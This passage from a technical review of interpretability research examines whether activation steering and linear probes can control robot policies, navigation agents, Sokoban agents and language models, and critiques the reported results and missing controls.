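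The decision to call a tool also seems to correspond to a direction in the model's activations. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a direction using one controlled set of requests, and it also worked on new tasks and interfaces. For tests in other domains, the researchers adjusted its strength using examples from the new domain, which fits Pinto's finding that a direction can transfer even when its calibration doesn't. In two other tests, they kept the strength fixed and the direction still worked.

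These vectors may be less specific than their names. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of an agent's behaviour, tested them in 1,800 agent runs, and concluded in the subtitle that they were "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits". If several vectors all change how willing an agent is to act on its own, steering successfully with one of them is weak evidence that it carries the named trait.

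### Robot neurons named after words

A vision-language-action model starts as a network that answers questions about images. It then learns to imitate expert robot movements, given camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave". Some of these models, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, output movements as special tokens. Others pass the activations to an action expert, a second network that produces continuous motor commands. Robot training doesn't reward either kind for using the word "fast" correctly, so an activation direction for that word may no longer affect how the robot moves.

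Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such directions among single neurons. Part of every transformer layer is a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. Multiplying wᵢ by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron represents. For example, a neuron that promotes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" might represent computer equipment. Häon and colleagues checked ten random neurons in each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it was built on, and found recognisable themes about equally often in both, so robot training had not erased them.

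They steered by choosing a group of neurons with a common theme, such as speed, and replacing each neuron's activation with a constant α. This adds (α − fᵢ(x))wᵢ to the residual stream for each neuron. The change varies with the input, but the neuron's contribution afterwards is always αwᵢ.

They first tested OpenVLA on ten simulated household tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. Activating "fast" neurons made the arm move 27.7% further per step on average than activating "slow" neurons. This figure doesn't compare either intervention with the unsteered model, so the difference could come entirely from the "slow" neurons. The standardised effects ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, which implies that in at least one setting the arm moved slightly further with "slow" than with "fast".

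The second test used π0-FAST on a real robot arm, with ten rollouts per condition. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on their own demonstrations, in which they had varied the height or speed of the movement without mentioning it in the instructions. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Activating "high" or "fast" neurons left the behaviour close to the unsteered baseline, and activating random neurons also made little difference. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect than steering.

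Only the height result involves a closed loop. For speed, the researchers computed the action under every condition at each step, but the arm executed only the unsteered one. The speed result therefore shows that steering reduced the size of the next movement, but not how the robot would perform if it executed those smaller movements.

### The same kind of neurons under stronger tests

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested similar edits on OpenVLA over whole episodes, aiming to make the robot's arm move higher or faster, and recorded whether the robot finished its task. The researchers compared holding activations constant with adjusting them from feedback, using either a PID controller or a small policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) that sets each neuron's activation separately. OpenVLA itself had learned by imitation. The table gives the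 arm's mean height, with the success rate in brackets, for four groups of simulated tasks.

| Tasks | Unsteered | Constant, α = 10 | Constant, α = 20 | PID | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.832 m (58.0%) | 0.817 m (51.0%) | 0.723 m (10.0%) | 0.828 m (54.0%) | 0.804 m (57.0%) |
| Goal | 1.056 m (77.5%) | 1.057 m (77.0%) | 1.041 m (41.0%) | 1.058 m (79.0%) | 1.062 m (82.0%) |
| Object | 0.212 m (72.0%) | 0.211 m (73.0%) | 0.203 m (33.5%) | 0.210 m (76.0%) | 0.211 m (77.0%) |
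| Spatial | 1.068 m (78.0%) | 1.073 m (84.0%) | 1.058 m (25.0%) | 1.068 m (75.0%) | 1.072 m (79.5%) |

Constant steering for height at α = 20 cut the average success rate from 71.4% to 27.4%, and the arm's mean height was lower than without steering in all four groups. Steering for speed at the same strength cut success to about 2%, and the arm moved faster in two groups and slower in the other two. The researchers interpret the results as a trade-off in which strong constant steering achieves the behaviour at the expense of the task, but the mean heights do not support this for height.

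The case for a trade-off rests partly on another measure, which adds up how far the arm is above a threshold throughout an episode. This total grows when an episode lasts longer, and a robot that fails may keep moving until time runs out. Longer episodes would explain all three changes seen with a second model, X-VLA, where constant steering nearly quadrupled the total while the mean height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 metres and success fell from 59% to 25%.

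Feedback kept the success rate near its unsteered level, but mostly because it steered very little. Under PID control, mean height changed by at most 4 millimetres in any group. The RL controller raised average success to 73.9% when the target was height and 76.1% when it was speed. It was rewarded partly for completing the task, so it may simply have learned small corrections that help the robot, much like the add-on controllers for quadrotors. The researchers trained a separate controller for each task.

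The clearest positive result came from BridgeData V2, a different set of pick-and-place tasks. The RL controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s, and the success rate rose from 40% to 48.9%. Constant steering reached 25.2 cm/s, but the success rate fell to 14.9%. On these tasks, the neurons seem to affect speed, and limiting the steering strength at the right moments preserves the robot's ability to complete them.

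Häon and colleagues may have got better results on the real arm partly because its training demonstrations deliberately included high and low, or fast and slow, versions of the same task, while the simulated policies' training had no such deliberate variety. Like Karvonen's chess models, which were trained on games by both strong and weak players, the robot policy had learned several ways to act, and steering could shift the choice between them.

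The two teams also chose neurons differently. Häon and colleagues used separate groups of neurons for opposite ideas, such as "high" and "low". The later researchers searched for neurons related to any of six words, including both "up" and "down", and kept the ten with the clearest meanings. Their PID controller applies the same strength to all ten, so if the set includes neurons for opposite directions, the controller strengthens both at once.

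A deeper problem is that a neuron is named for the words it promotes, but its effect on the robot depends on the actions it promotes. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue that naming directions by projecting them onto a vocabulary doesn't carry over cleanly to these models. A vector that promotes the word "fast" doesn't necessarily promote the tokens for large movements. Training has to create that connection, and it may do so for some words and robots but not for others.

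In one small test, neurons associated with words still influenced a navigation model's movements. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, studied DualVLN, which follows directions in everyday language through buildings. When they activated neurons associated with "left" and suppressed those associated with "right", left turns rose by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%, even though the movements come from a separate network that never outputs these words. The test covered only five episodes, and Makowski and colleagues report no control using random neurons.

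### One edit, two robot models

Jin and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features instead of named neurons. They chose features based on when each became active, such as when the gripper closed, so the choice didn't depend on words. As in the CLIP experiments, they edited the features and added only the resulting change in the autoencoder's output to the model's activations, so whatever the autoencoder fails to capture stays the same.

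Before editing any features, Jin and colleagues tested whether robots could still complete tasks using activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, with ten rollouts per task. In the middle of OpenVLA, the rebuilt activations kept 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. The much more accurate π0.5, whose action expert outputs continuous movements, maintained a success rate above 95% at every layer tested.

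The researchers attribute the difference to how the models output actions. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin. In failed episodes, the arm usually came to a near stop. The camera image then stayed the same, so no new visual input prompted the policy to start moving again. Comparing activations alone would not have revealed this feedback loop.

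The edits had different effects in the two models. In OpenVLA, changing one of the selected features could measurably lower the success rate. In π0.5, single-feature edits to the vision-language part had almost no effect, whereas edits to the action expert made it fail for nearly every activity-based selection of features. A lower success rate shows that a feature matters to the robot, but this is only a first step towards deliberately making the robot do something else.

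### Filtering activations with COAST

Some edits to the action expert improve robots' success rates, as Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*. They recorded activations from successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the contrast doesn't depend on words. COAST uses these activations to build a filter that weakens some directions more than others, rather than subtracting one set's average from the other's.

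It starts with the directions in which activations vary. If λ is the variance along a direction, a filter fitted to one group gives that direction the weight

μ = λ / (λ + a⁻²)

where a is a constant that sets how much variance counts as large. The weight is near 1 for directions with high variance and near 0 for the rest. Let μ₊ be the weight from successes and μ₋ the weight from failures. For a direction that both filters share, the combined weight for "success and not failure" is

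μ = 1 / (1/μ₊ + 1/(1 − μ₋) − 1)

and steering multiplies the activation along that direction by 1 − β + βμ, where β is the steering strength.

Suppose a = 1 and β = 0.5. A direction with a variance of 9 in both successes and failures has a weight of 0.9 in each group. These weights combine to about 0.10, so steering multiplies the direction by 0.55. If the variance is 9 in successes but only 0.11 in failures, the combined weight is about 0.82 and steering multiplies the direction by 0.91. The filter mostly preserves directions that vary a lot in successful attempts but little in failed ones.

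The table compares success rates without steering, with a plain difference-of-means vector, with sparse autoencoder features, and with the simplest contrastive version of COAST. All the policies had learned by imitation.

| Tasks | Policy | Unsteered | Plain vector | Autoencoder | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 7 tasks | π0.5 | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| RoboCasa, 7 tasks | GR00T N1.5 | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
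| RoboCasa, 7 tasks | Diffusion Policy | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |
| LIBERO, 10 tasks | π0.5 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| LIBERO, 9 tasks | π0-FAST | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| MetaWorld, 10 tasks | π0.5 | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| MetaWorld, 10 tasks | π0-FAST | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |

Plain vectors gained about 5 points on average and COAST about 19. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of directions involved. In π0.5, success and failure differ along roughly 1% of the action expert's 1,024 dimensions, or about ten, but a plain vector can use only one direction.

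Diffusion Policy, listed in the table, has no pretrained vision-language model, but COAST still raised its success rate on RoboCasa by 13 points, compared with 15 and 16 points for the two policies that have one. Plain vectors also worked about as well on Diffusion Policy as on the others. This kind of steering therefore doesn't seem to depend much on what a robot policy learned from text.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. On LIBERO and MetaWorld, fully trained policies rarely fail, so the researchers used versions from early in fine-tuning, which leave more room for improvement. The test samples were also small. The researchers fitted and tuned the method on 15 rollouts per task and report 30 test rollouts, but nearly all of π0.5's success rates on individual tasks are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 test rollouts. If so, a single episode changes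 a task's success rate by about 7 percentage points.

COAST also lacks the most important control, which would shrink the activations equally in every direction, or shrink all but a random 1% of directions. If only 1% of directions keep a high weight, steering multiplies nearly all the others by about 1 − β, so the edit mainly shrinks the activations. That shrinking might achieve part of the gain regardless of which directions are preserved. The comparison with plain vectors doesn't rule this out because adding a plain vector doesn't shrink the activations.

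Miao and colleagues also report that a filter fitted on one task often helps with another, especially when the two tasks have similar failures. However, some of the reported gains can't be correct. For example, π0.5 already completed a stand-mixer task 67% of the time, so the reported gain of 54 points would mean a success rate of 121%. The gains on the original tasks don't have this problem.

On a real robot, the researchers ran 15 trials of each of three tasks: opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Steering raised the success rate of π0.5 by about 40 percentage points on average. It raised success on the microwave task to 46%, even though the researchers had only one successful attempt from which to build the filter. The policy had no fine-tuning on these tasks, so these results are the best evidence that COAST helps policies other than the half-trained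 ones in simulation.

### Making a navigation model think first

The closest match to ordinary language-model steering comes from AwareVLN, another navigation model. At each step, it either writes out its reasoning before choosing a movement or outputs the movement directly. With its usual camera, it reasoned 12% of the time. When Makowski and colleagues switched to a lower, wide-angle camera like the one on their robot, the rate fell to 3%.

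They computed the difference between the model's mean activations when reasoning and when acting directly, then added it at one layer as the model produced its first output token. The table shows how often the model then reasoned in 306 simulated situations with the new camera.

| Steering strength | Mean vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
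| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The contrast with random vectors is nearly as clear as possible. The behaviour is also easy to steer, because the vector only has to change the first token from the start of a movement to the start of an explanation. The model then continues with reasoning it has already learned to produce.

To test whether the extra reasoning helps the robot, the researchers ran the model in eight real places with twelve instructions. An operator let the unsteered robot navigate until it took a wrong turn without correcting itself or got stuck in a loop, then turned on steering. The robot succeeded in 37.2% of trials without steering and 74.4% after the interventions. These percentages correspond to 16 and 32 successes in 43 trials, so steering rescued 16 of 27 failed attempts.

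The second figure includes the first, since the operator never steered a robot that was already succeeding. It also includes the benefit of a person noticing the mistake. A lost robot might sometimes recover if the operator let it continue or added a random vector, but the experiment didn't test either. Random vectors failed to restore reasoning in simulation, but that doesn't show how often a robot would find its way without reasoning.

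### A probe for task progress

Linear probes are another source of directions for robot models. Buurmeijer and colleagues used them to decode and steer actions and physical states, pairing a probe that estimates a feature with a controller that edits it. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, applied similar tools to a more abstract quantity in π0.5, the share of a task that remains. At step t of a demonstration with T steps, it is

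τ = 1 − t/T

so it falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They used a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on ten manipulation tasks with 500 demonstrations each. A linear probe at the first layer after the image encoder, which they call layer 0, predicted τ with an R² of 0.95.

The probe had learned less about the task than this score suggests. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's estimate of progress barely changed. The estimate was probably based on the image, regardless of whether the robot was handling the right object. They trained another probe, at layer 10, to predict no progress when the instruction named the wrong object. Its estimates did change with the instruction, but its R² on normal episodes was only 0.33.

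Bhardwaj and colleagues then tried to make the robot act as if it were further along by a fifth of the task. They made the smallest edit that would change the layer-0 probe's output by the desired amount, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in Sokoban. Probes at later layers detected no increase in progress, and the robot's actions stayed far from the demonstration's actions at that later point. They concluded that task progress is decodable but not steerable.

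The test is too narrow to support that conclusion for the model as a whole. It covers five demonstrations with five injections each, all using one edit size at one layer. The probe's output at that layer did not depend on the instruction. The layer-10 direction did respond to the instruction, but the researchers did not inject it. The smallest edit that changes a very accurate probe's output can also be tiny compared with normal variation in the activations. Since the edit's effect had disappeared by the next layer, a natural next test would have been a larger edit, or one repeated at several layers as in Othello-GPT.

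It is also unclear what should count as success. If the robot hasn't yet picked up the pear, acting as it would a fifth of an episode later might mean opening an empty gripper over the plate. The camera image still showed the pear on the table, so a policy that still responds to its camera could reasonably be expected not to do this.

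## Why can a quantity be decodable and still not be steerable?

A linear probe estimates a quantity from activations, but its weights don't show which activations the rest of the network uses. Editing activations along the probe direction can therefore raise the probe's output while barely changing the agent's behaviour.

### A probe that edits the wrong activation

Suppose a robot policy has a layer with two activations, each equal to an object's height plus random noise, and the noise is three times as large in the second. The most accurate unbiased estimate of the height weights each activation in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so a good probe has weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But the action head, which turns activations into motor commands at the end of the network, uses only the second activation.

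The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 is

w / ‖w‖² = (0.9, 0.1) / 0.82 = (1.098, 0.122)

The action head receives only the 0.122 change, so the robot acts as if the object were 0.12 higher instead of 1 higher. An edit 8.2 times as large, (9, 1), would produce the intended action, but it would also push the first activation nine units too high, which could disrupt any other part of the network that uses it.

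A difference of means works better here. Raising the object by 1 raises both activations by 1 on average, so the vector is (1, 1), and adding it has the full effect on the action. Noise doesn't change this vector because it averages out.

Taufeeque and colleagues gave a similar reason why the agent-direction probes in Sokoban predicted moves much better than they changed them.

### What the last layer of a language model guarantees

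Language models partly escape this problem because of how they choose tokens, as Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, explain. The model has a fixed vector g for every token. It scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the final activation h, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(A|h) = exp(h · g_A) / Σⱼ exp(h · gⱼ)

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in a comparison of two tokens:

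log [p(A|h) / p(B|h)] = h · (g_A − g_B)

Adding αv to h changes these log-odds by αv · (g_A − g_B), whatever the prompt. If that change is 1, the odds of A against B rise by a factor of about 2.7. If A is "she" and B is "he", a probe trained to predict which comes next also estimates g_A − g_B, because the log-odds are exactly linear in h. At this layer, the direction used to predict the choice can therefore also be used to steer it.

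The guarantee doesn't extend to the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. Edits there pass through many nonlinear layers, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of a direction inside a language model depends on the context.

Even at the last layer, the guarantee doesn't rule out side effects on other tokens. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B from base verbs such as "maintain" towards third-person forms such as "maintains", and at intermediate strengths much of the probability went to the unrelated word "to". They describe adding a probe vector to an activation as a type mismatch, because the vector represents a way of measuring activations rather than a change in them. Their alternative adds the probe vector to the probability-weighted average of the token vectors, then finds the activation that produces this new average. They prove that this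 method reaches a given probe output with the smallest possible change to the model's probabilities, measured by KL divergence.

A continuous action head has no such fixed link. It is typically a nonlinear network, so the same edit can change the movement by different amounts depending on the other activations. The response can also differ between adding and subtracting a vector, as it did with the cheese vector. Policies that output movements as tokens, such as OpenVLA, do have the fixed link, but only as far as the motor command. Raising the gripper, for example, lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it. A chatbot's text is the behaviour researchers measure, with no physical process between output and measurement.

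### Probes that include the planned action

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, include this dependence on actions and states in the probe itself. An ordinary probe, which they call static, estimates the current value ψ(x) of some quantity in state x:

ψ(x) ≈ w · h

Their action-conditioned probe estimates the value after the robot has carried out a planned sequence of actions u:

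ψ(F_u(x)) ≈ w(u) · h

Here F_u(x) is the resulting state. The weights w(u) are a linear function of the sequence's signature, a list of numbers that summarises the planned motor commands. The first numbers are the totals of each command, and later ones depend on the order of the commands. For example, a cart that turns left and then drives forward ends up further left than one that drives first and then turns, although both turn and drive the same total amounts. One of the later numbers adds up the driving done after each turn, which distinguishes the two.

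Jeong and colleagues prove that, for smooth enough dynamics and a short enough time, there are activations from which probes of this form can predict several quantities as accurately as desired. They construct those activations from the equations of motion, so the proof doesn't show that a trained network would have them.

A second theorem gives conditions under which steering must work. It assumes a policy that chooses at random among action sequences, with probabilities that depend on the activations in the same way as in the last layer of a language model:

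π(u|h) ∝ μ(u) exp(h · S(u))

S(u) is the signature and μ(u) is a fixed preference for some sequences over others. The theorem also assumes that the probe is exactly right about every possible sequence. In each state, there is then a direction along which steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each sequence by exp(αψ), where ψ is the value the sequence leads to, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The expected value can never fall as α increases, because

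dE[ψ]/dα = Var[ψ]

and a variance is never negative.

Suppose a policy raises an object by 0, 1 or 2 cm with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Steering at α = 1 changes the probabilities to about 7%, 39% and 53%, which increases the expected rise from 1 cm to 1.46 cm. If the policy always raised the object by exactly 1 cm, the variance would be zero, so steering would do nothing at any strength.

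The theorem covers one action sequence from one starting state, and its direction generally changes from state to state, unlike an ordinary steering vector. Jeong and colleagues confirmed the result on a simulated cart with 671 possible action sequences. The cart's expected sideways position rose from 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8, and eventually levelled off at 0.688 because no available sequence went further. They built the policy to meet the theorem's assumptions, so the test checks the algebra but provides little evidence about trained policies.

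### A test on OpenVLA-OFT

The more informative test used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA trained on demonstrations rather than reward. Its action head is a small nonlinear network that turns the last layer's activations into eight continuous movements at a time. The head always produces the same movements from the same activations, so the theorem does not apply to it, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge.

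The simulated robot had to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. In 404 states, the researchers tried the policy's own eight movements and 31 slightly altered versions, and recorded where the mugs ended up.

Static probes predicted the current heights of the two mugs with R² values of 0.96 and 0.97. The same outputs predicted the heights after the eight movements with R² values of only 0.64 and 0.62. Adding an action-conditioned estimate of the change raised these values to 0.95 and 0.96.

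Most of that improvement doesn't require knowing the action. A plain linear probe for the expected change, with no information about which of the 32 versions the robot would carry out, already raised R² to 0.92 for both mugs. The last layer largely determines what the policy is about to do, and the other 31 versions were small variations on that. Knowing the action helps more in predicting the change itself. For the yellow-and-white mug's movement along one horizontal axis, R² was 0.66 for the plain probe, 0.80 for a probe that gave an action the same effect in every state, and 0.90 for one that let the effect vary with the state.

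To steer the policy, Jeong and colleagues combined the probe with the derivatives of the action head:

d = Jᵀq

The probe's vector q describes how the predicted outcome changes with the action, and the matrix J describes how the action changes with the activations. In the two-activation example, J would be (0, 1), so d would edit only the activation that the head uses.

They compared d with the action-conditioned probe's direction, the static probe's direction, random directions and the best local direction according to the simulator. All the edits had the same size, at most 4% of the length of the activation vector. The table gives the median difference in outcome, in millimetres, between the strongest positive and negative edits.

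| Quantity | Simulator's direction | Probe and action head (d) | Action-conditioned probe alone | Static probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | +9.5 | +9.8 | +0.4 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| White mug height | +12.9 | +12.9 | +2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow-and-white mug height | +11.6 | +11.2 | +5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug closer to its plate | +12.3 | +11.9 | +7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
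| Yellow-and-white mug closer to its plate | +12.4 | +12.2 | +9.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |
| Gripper closer to white mug | +9.0 | +8.9 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Gripper closer to yellow-and-white mug | +9.4 | +9.3 | +1.7 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

When steering with d, the quantity rose steadily with steering strength in 138 of 140 states (20 for each quantity), and the effect nearly matched steering with the simulator's direction. Jeong and colleagues had selected states in which the choice of action strongly affected the quantity. If the robot hasn't yet touched a mug, for example, no edit could be expected to make it lift the mug.

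Static probes predicted the current heights almost perfectly, but steering along their directions often had the opposite of the intended effect. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may be compensating for what it perceives, as a driver slows down when the speedometer reads too high, but they did not test this.

Another explanation is that the last layer encodes the next movement as well as the current scene. If a high gripper usually comes down next, as it does when the robot reaches for a mug, a probe for height will partly rely on activations that cause a descent, and strengthening them will lower the gripper. Steering at an earlier layer, before the network has computed the next movement, might help distinguish these explanations. The task-progress probe in π0.5 was also static, so an action-conditioned direction might still work even though that probe failed to steer the model.

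Jeong and colleagues then steered the robot for 2.4 seconds in one episode, recalculating d before each of six groups of movements. Without steering, the gripper ended 11.8 cm from the white mug. Steering towards the mug reduced this to 9 cm, and steering away increased it to 20 cm. Steering towards the yellow-and-white mug instead changed the robot's path, reducing the distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the robot still headed for the white one.

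These results all come from a single task, and the effects of single edits span about a centimetre. The method also needs the action head's derivatives at every state. These take little compute when the head is small and comes directly after the edited layer, but an edit further back would require derivatives through more of the network. It is also unclear what researchers gain by editing activations this close to the output. The probe already estimates which changes in action would raise the mug, so they could use it to adjust the motor commands directly.

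### The same gap in language models

Quantities in language models can also be decodable but not steerable, so finding one in an agent is not by itself evidence that agents are harder to steer.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a range of directions between the best-separating probe and the difference of means:

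w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-activation example, Δμ is (1, 1) and the second activation has nine times the noise variance of the first. At λ = 0 the formula gives the probe's weights, which are in a ratio of 9 to 1. If the variances are 1 and 9, the ratio of the weights falls to 1.8 to 1 at λ = 9 and approaches 1 to 1 as λ grows.

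Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in every case the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The best truthfulness probes ranked a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time, but as steering vectors they had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and some directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering tests used the same texts.

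Probe directions sometimes steer better than the difference of means. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies models that receive conflicting instructions. The difference of means separated the cases best but raised the steering score only from 0.132 to 0.156, whereas the average of four probe directions, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 0.530.

A difference-of-means vector also failed to steer Gemma 3 4B in Walsh and Barkett's *Representation Without Control* (2026). The study tested whether the model, like people, tends to take more risk after a paper loss than after a settled one. Walsh and Barkett computed the vector from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled, and it ranked 91.1% of new pairs correctly. They then added it at the last token while the model chose a bet and a level of risk. The median change in both the bet and the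 risk level was zero at all five steering strengths.

Pushing towards "settled" and pushing the other way both raised the average bet slightly. Walsh and Barkett argue that if the edit had merely been too weak, the two directions would still have had opposite effects. This argument isn't convincing, because a weak enough edit would have no clear effect either way. They also tested only one layer, so a different layer might have worked.

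Some quantities may be poor targets for steering because they are results of the model's work, not choices it makes. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe ranked a random answer that would turn out correct above one that would turn out wrong 75.8% of the time. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction for success, and none consistently improved the answers. The tests were small, and the probe-based directions came from earlier probes, not from this one. Still, a probe can predict failure without containing the information needed to prevent it, and a single vector seems unlikely to supply a missing step in a proof.

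Training can also make a quantity easier to decode without giving it much more influence. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) follows language models of up to 12 billion parameters through training. In the largest model, the signal along a probe direction grew 57-fold. Across all the models, the signal's effect on the output stayed below 0.11% of its size, and in the three largest the effect was too small to measure reliably.

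Using a probe to check whether an edit has worked is therefore risky. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), steering changed an internal measure on every dataset but hardly changed the judged behaviour on most of them. For flattery, one edit made the internal measure negative at the strength where the judge's score was highest.

Many decodable quantities are steerable, though. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found a direction that separates English from Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B. Adding it to English prompts produced text with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. In *Don't Ask* (2026), stronger steering along probe directions moved responses further towards the intended concept in 30 of 32 model-concept pairs. Steering the language probably works so well because language directly determines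 which tokens the model should output, which is where the last layer's fixed link helps most.

A quantity can also be steerable without being decodable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, on six models. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on prompts with and without worked examples. Nadaf also fed intermediate activations directly into the output layer, as Billa did, to check whether they already encoded the correct answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although this readout failed at every layer. The reverse happened in only 3.

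A small nonlinear network could decode the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. In the other 5, none of Nadaf's methods could find it. A researcher who tried steering only where the answer was decodable would have missed vectors that worked.

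## Which features of architecture and training make steering work?

Agents that respond well to steering usually differ from the others in architecture, training, game and type of edit all at once. A factor has strong support only if an experiment changed it and kept everything else the same, and few experiments on agents come close to doing this. The closest are comparisons of Sokoban networks with different shapes and comparisons of language models before and after reinforcement learning.

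### Edits that need a location

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of its grid. A pattern across the channels therefore means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, and a researcher can split an edit into two parts:

h[x, y] ← h[x, y] + m[x, y] · v

Here v has one number per channel and is the same at every position, while m determines where to add it. In the Sokoban experiments, m was 1 on a few chosen squares and 0 elsewhere. For the constant that redirected the multi-target maze agent, m was 1 at every position. A cheese vector mixes v and m because all its values come from one maze, so it works only near the cheese's original position.

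Bush and colleagues tested whether the Sokoban agent organises its plan by time instead of place. They trained probes on a layer's whole state to predict which action the agent would take one to ten steps later. Although these probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones, they only slightly outperformed probes trained on the raw board. The agent therefore seems to have a linear direction for pushing the box on a particular square left, but not for moving left five steps from now.

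The grid inside the network doesn't always line up with the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) matched each channel's activations to future moves, they allowed for shifts of up to two squares in any direction, and many channels fitted best with a shift. An edit to a channel can therefore miss its target if it's made at the same coordinates as the intended board square.

The same architecture can store its plans differently in another game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Single-square probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but 3×3 probes were much better at predicting its direction. Probes showed little sign of the whole-episode directions found in Sokoban. The agent often seemed to head for a nearby target, such as a pill that lets it eat ghosts, and then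 change large parts of its plan. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and they did not edit the agent's activations.

Policies for simulated robots often use fully connected layers, which have no grid. Bush and colleagues expect that researchers would have to probe all the activations in such a layer together. There seems to be no experiment that compares edits to convolutional and fully connected agents trained on the same game, so it is unclear whether a grid makes steering easier overall or only more local.

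### Why single channels carry meaning

Taufeeque and colleagues could describe the function of 75 of their Sokoban agent's 96 channels, and single-channel edits controlled its movement better than probe directions did. One likely reason is the gates in its recurrent layers. Leaving out the indices for layer and time, each layer updates its cell state c and hidden state h by

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

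The layer computes f, i, j and o from the board and earlier activations, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by the matching channel, so a gate can strengthen or block a channel but can't mix two channels.

Suppose two channels hold plans to push a box right and down, each with a strength of 1. A gate of (1, 0) keeps the first plan and removes the second. If the network instead stored the sum of the strengths in one channel and their difference in the other, the channels would hold (2, 0). Keeping only the plan to push right would then require changing these values to (1, 1), but a gate multiplies each channel separately, so it can't turn the 0 into a 1. Training therefore favours a separate channel for each plan that the network needs to block or keep.

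The same agent's encoder, which processes the image of the board, has no such pressure. It consists of two convolutions with nothing nonlinear between them, so the second can undo any mixing of channels by the first. Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret the encoder only after multiplying its weights together with those of the gates. Similarly, few operations in a transformer act on individual numbers in the residual stream, which is one reason researchers look for directions there.

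Single-channel coding recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of the agent and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each channel predicted future moves. They found 28 to 36 planning channels per copy, compared with 38 in the original. The automatic labels matched the manual ones only fairly well, with an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100.

All five copies have gates, however, so comparing them can't show that gates are the cause. The maze network has no gates, and editing its channel 55 alone could redirect the mouse. But its layers set negative values to zero separately in each channel, which might have a similar but weaker effect. A direct test would be to train the same agent with and without gates.

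### Superposition and the width of a layer

In superposition, features share channels, so editing one disturbs the others by an amount that depends on how much their directions overlap. The disturbance tends to be larger in a narrow layer, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√d. The magnitude is about 0.18 for the 32 channels at a Sokoban square and 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B Chat.

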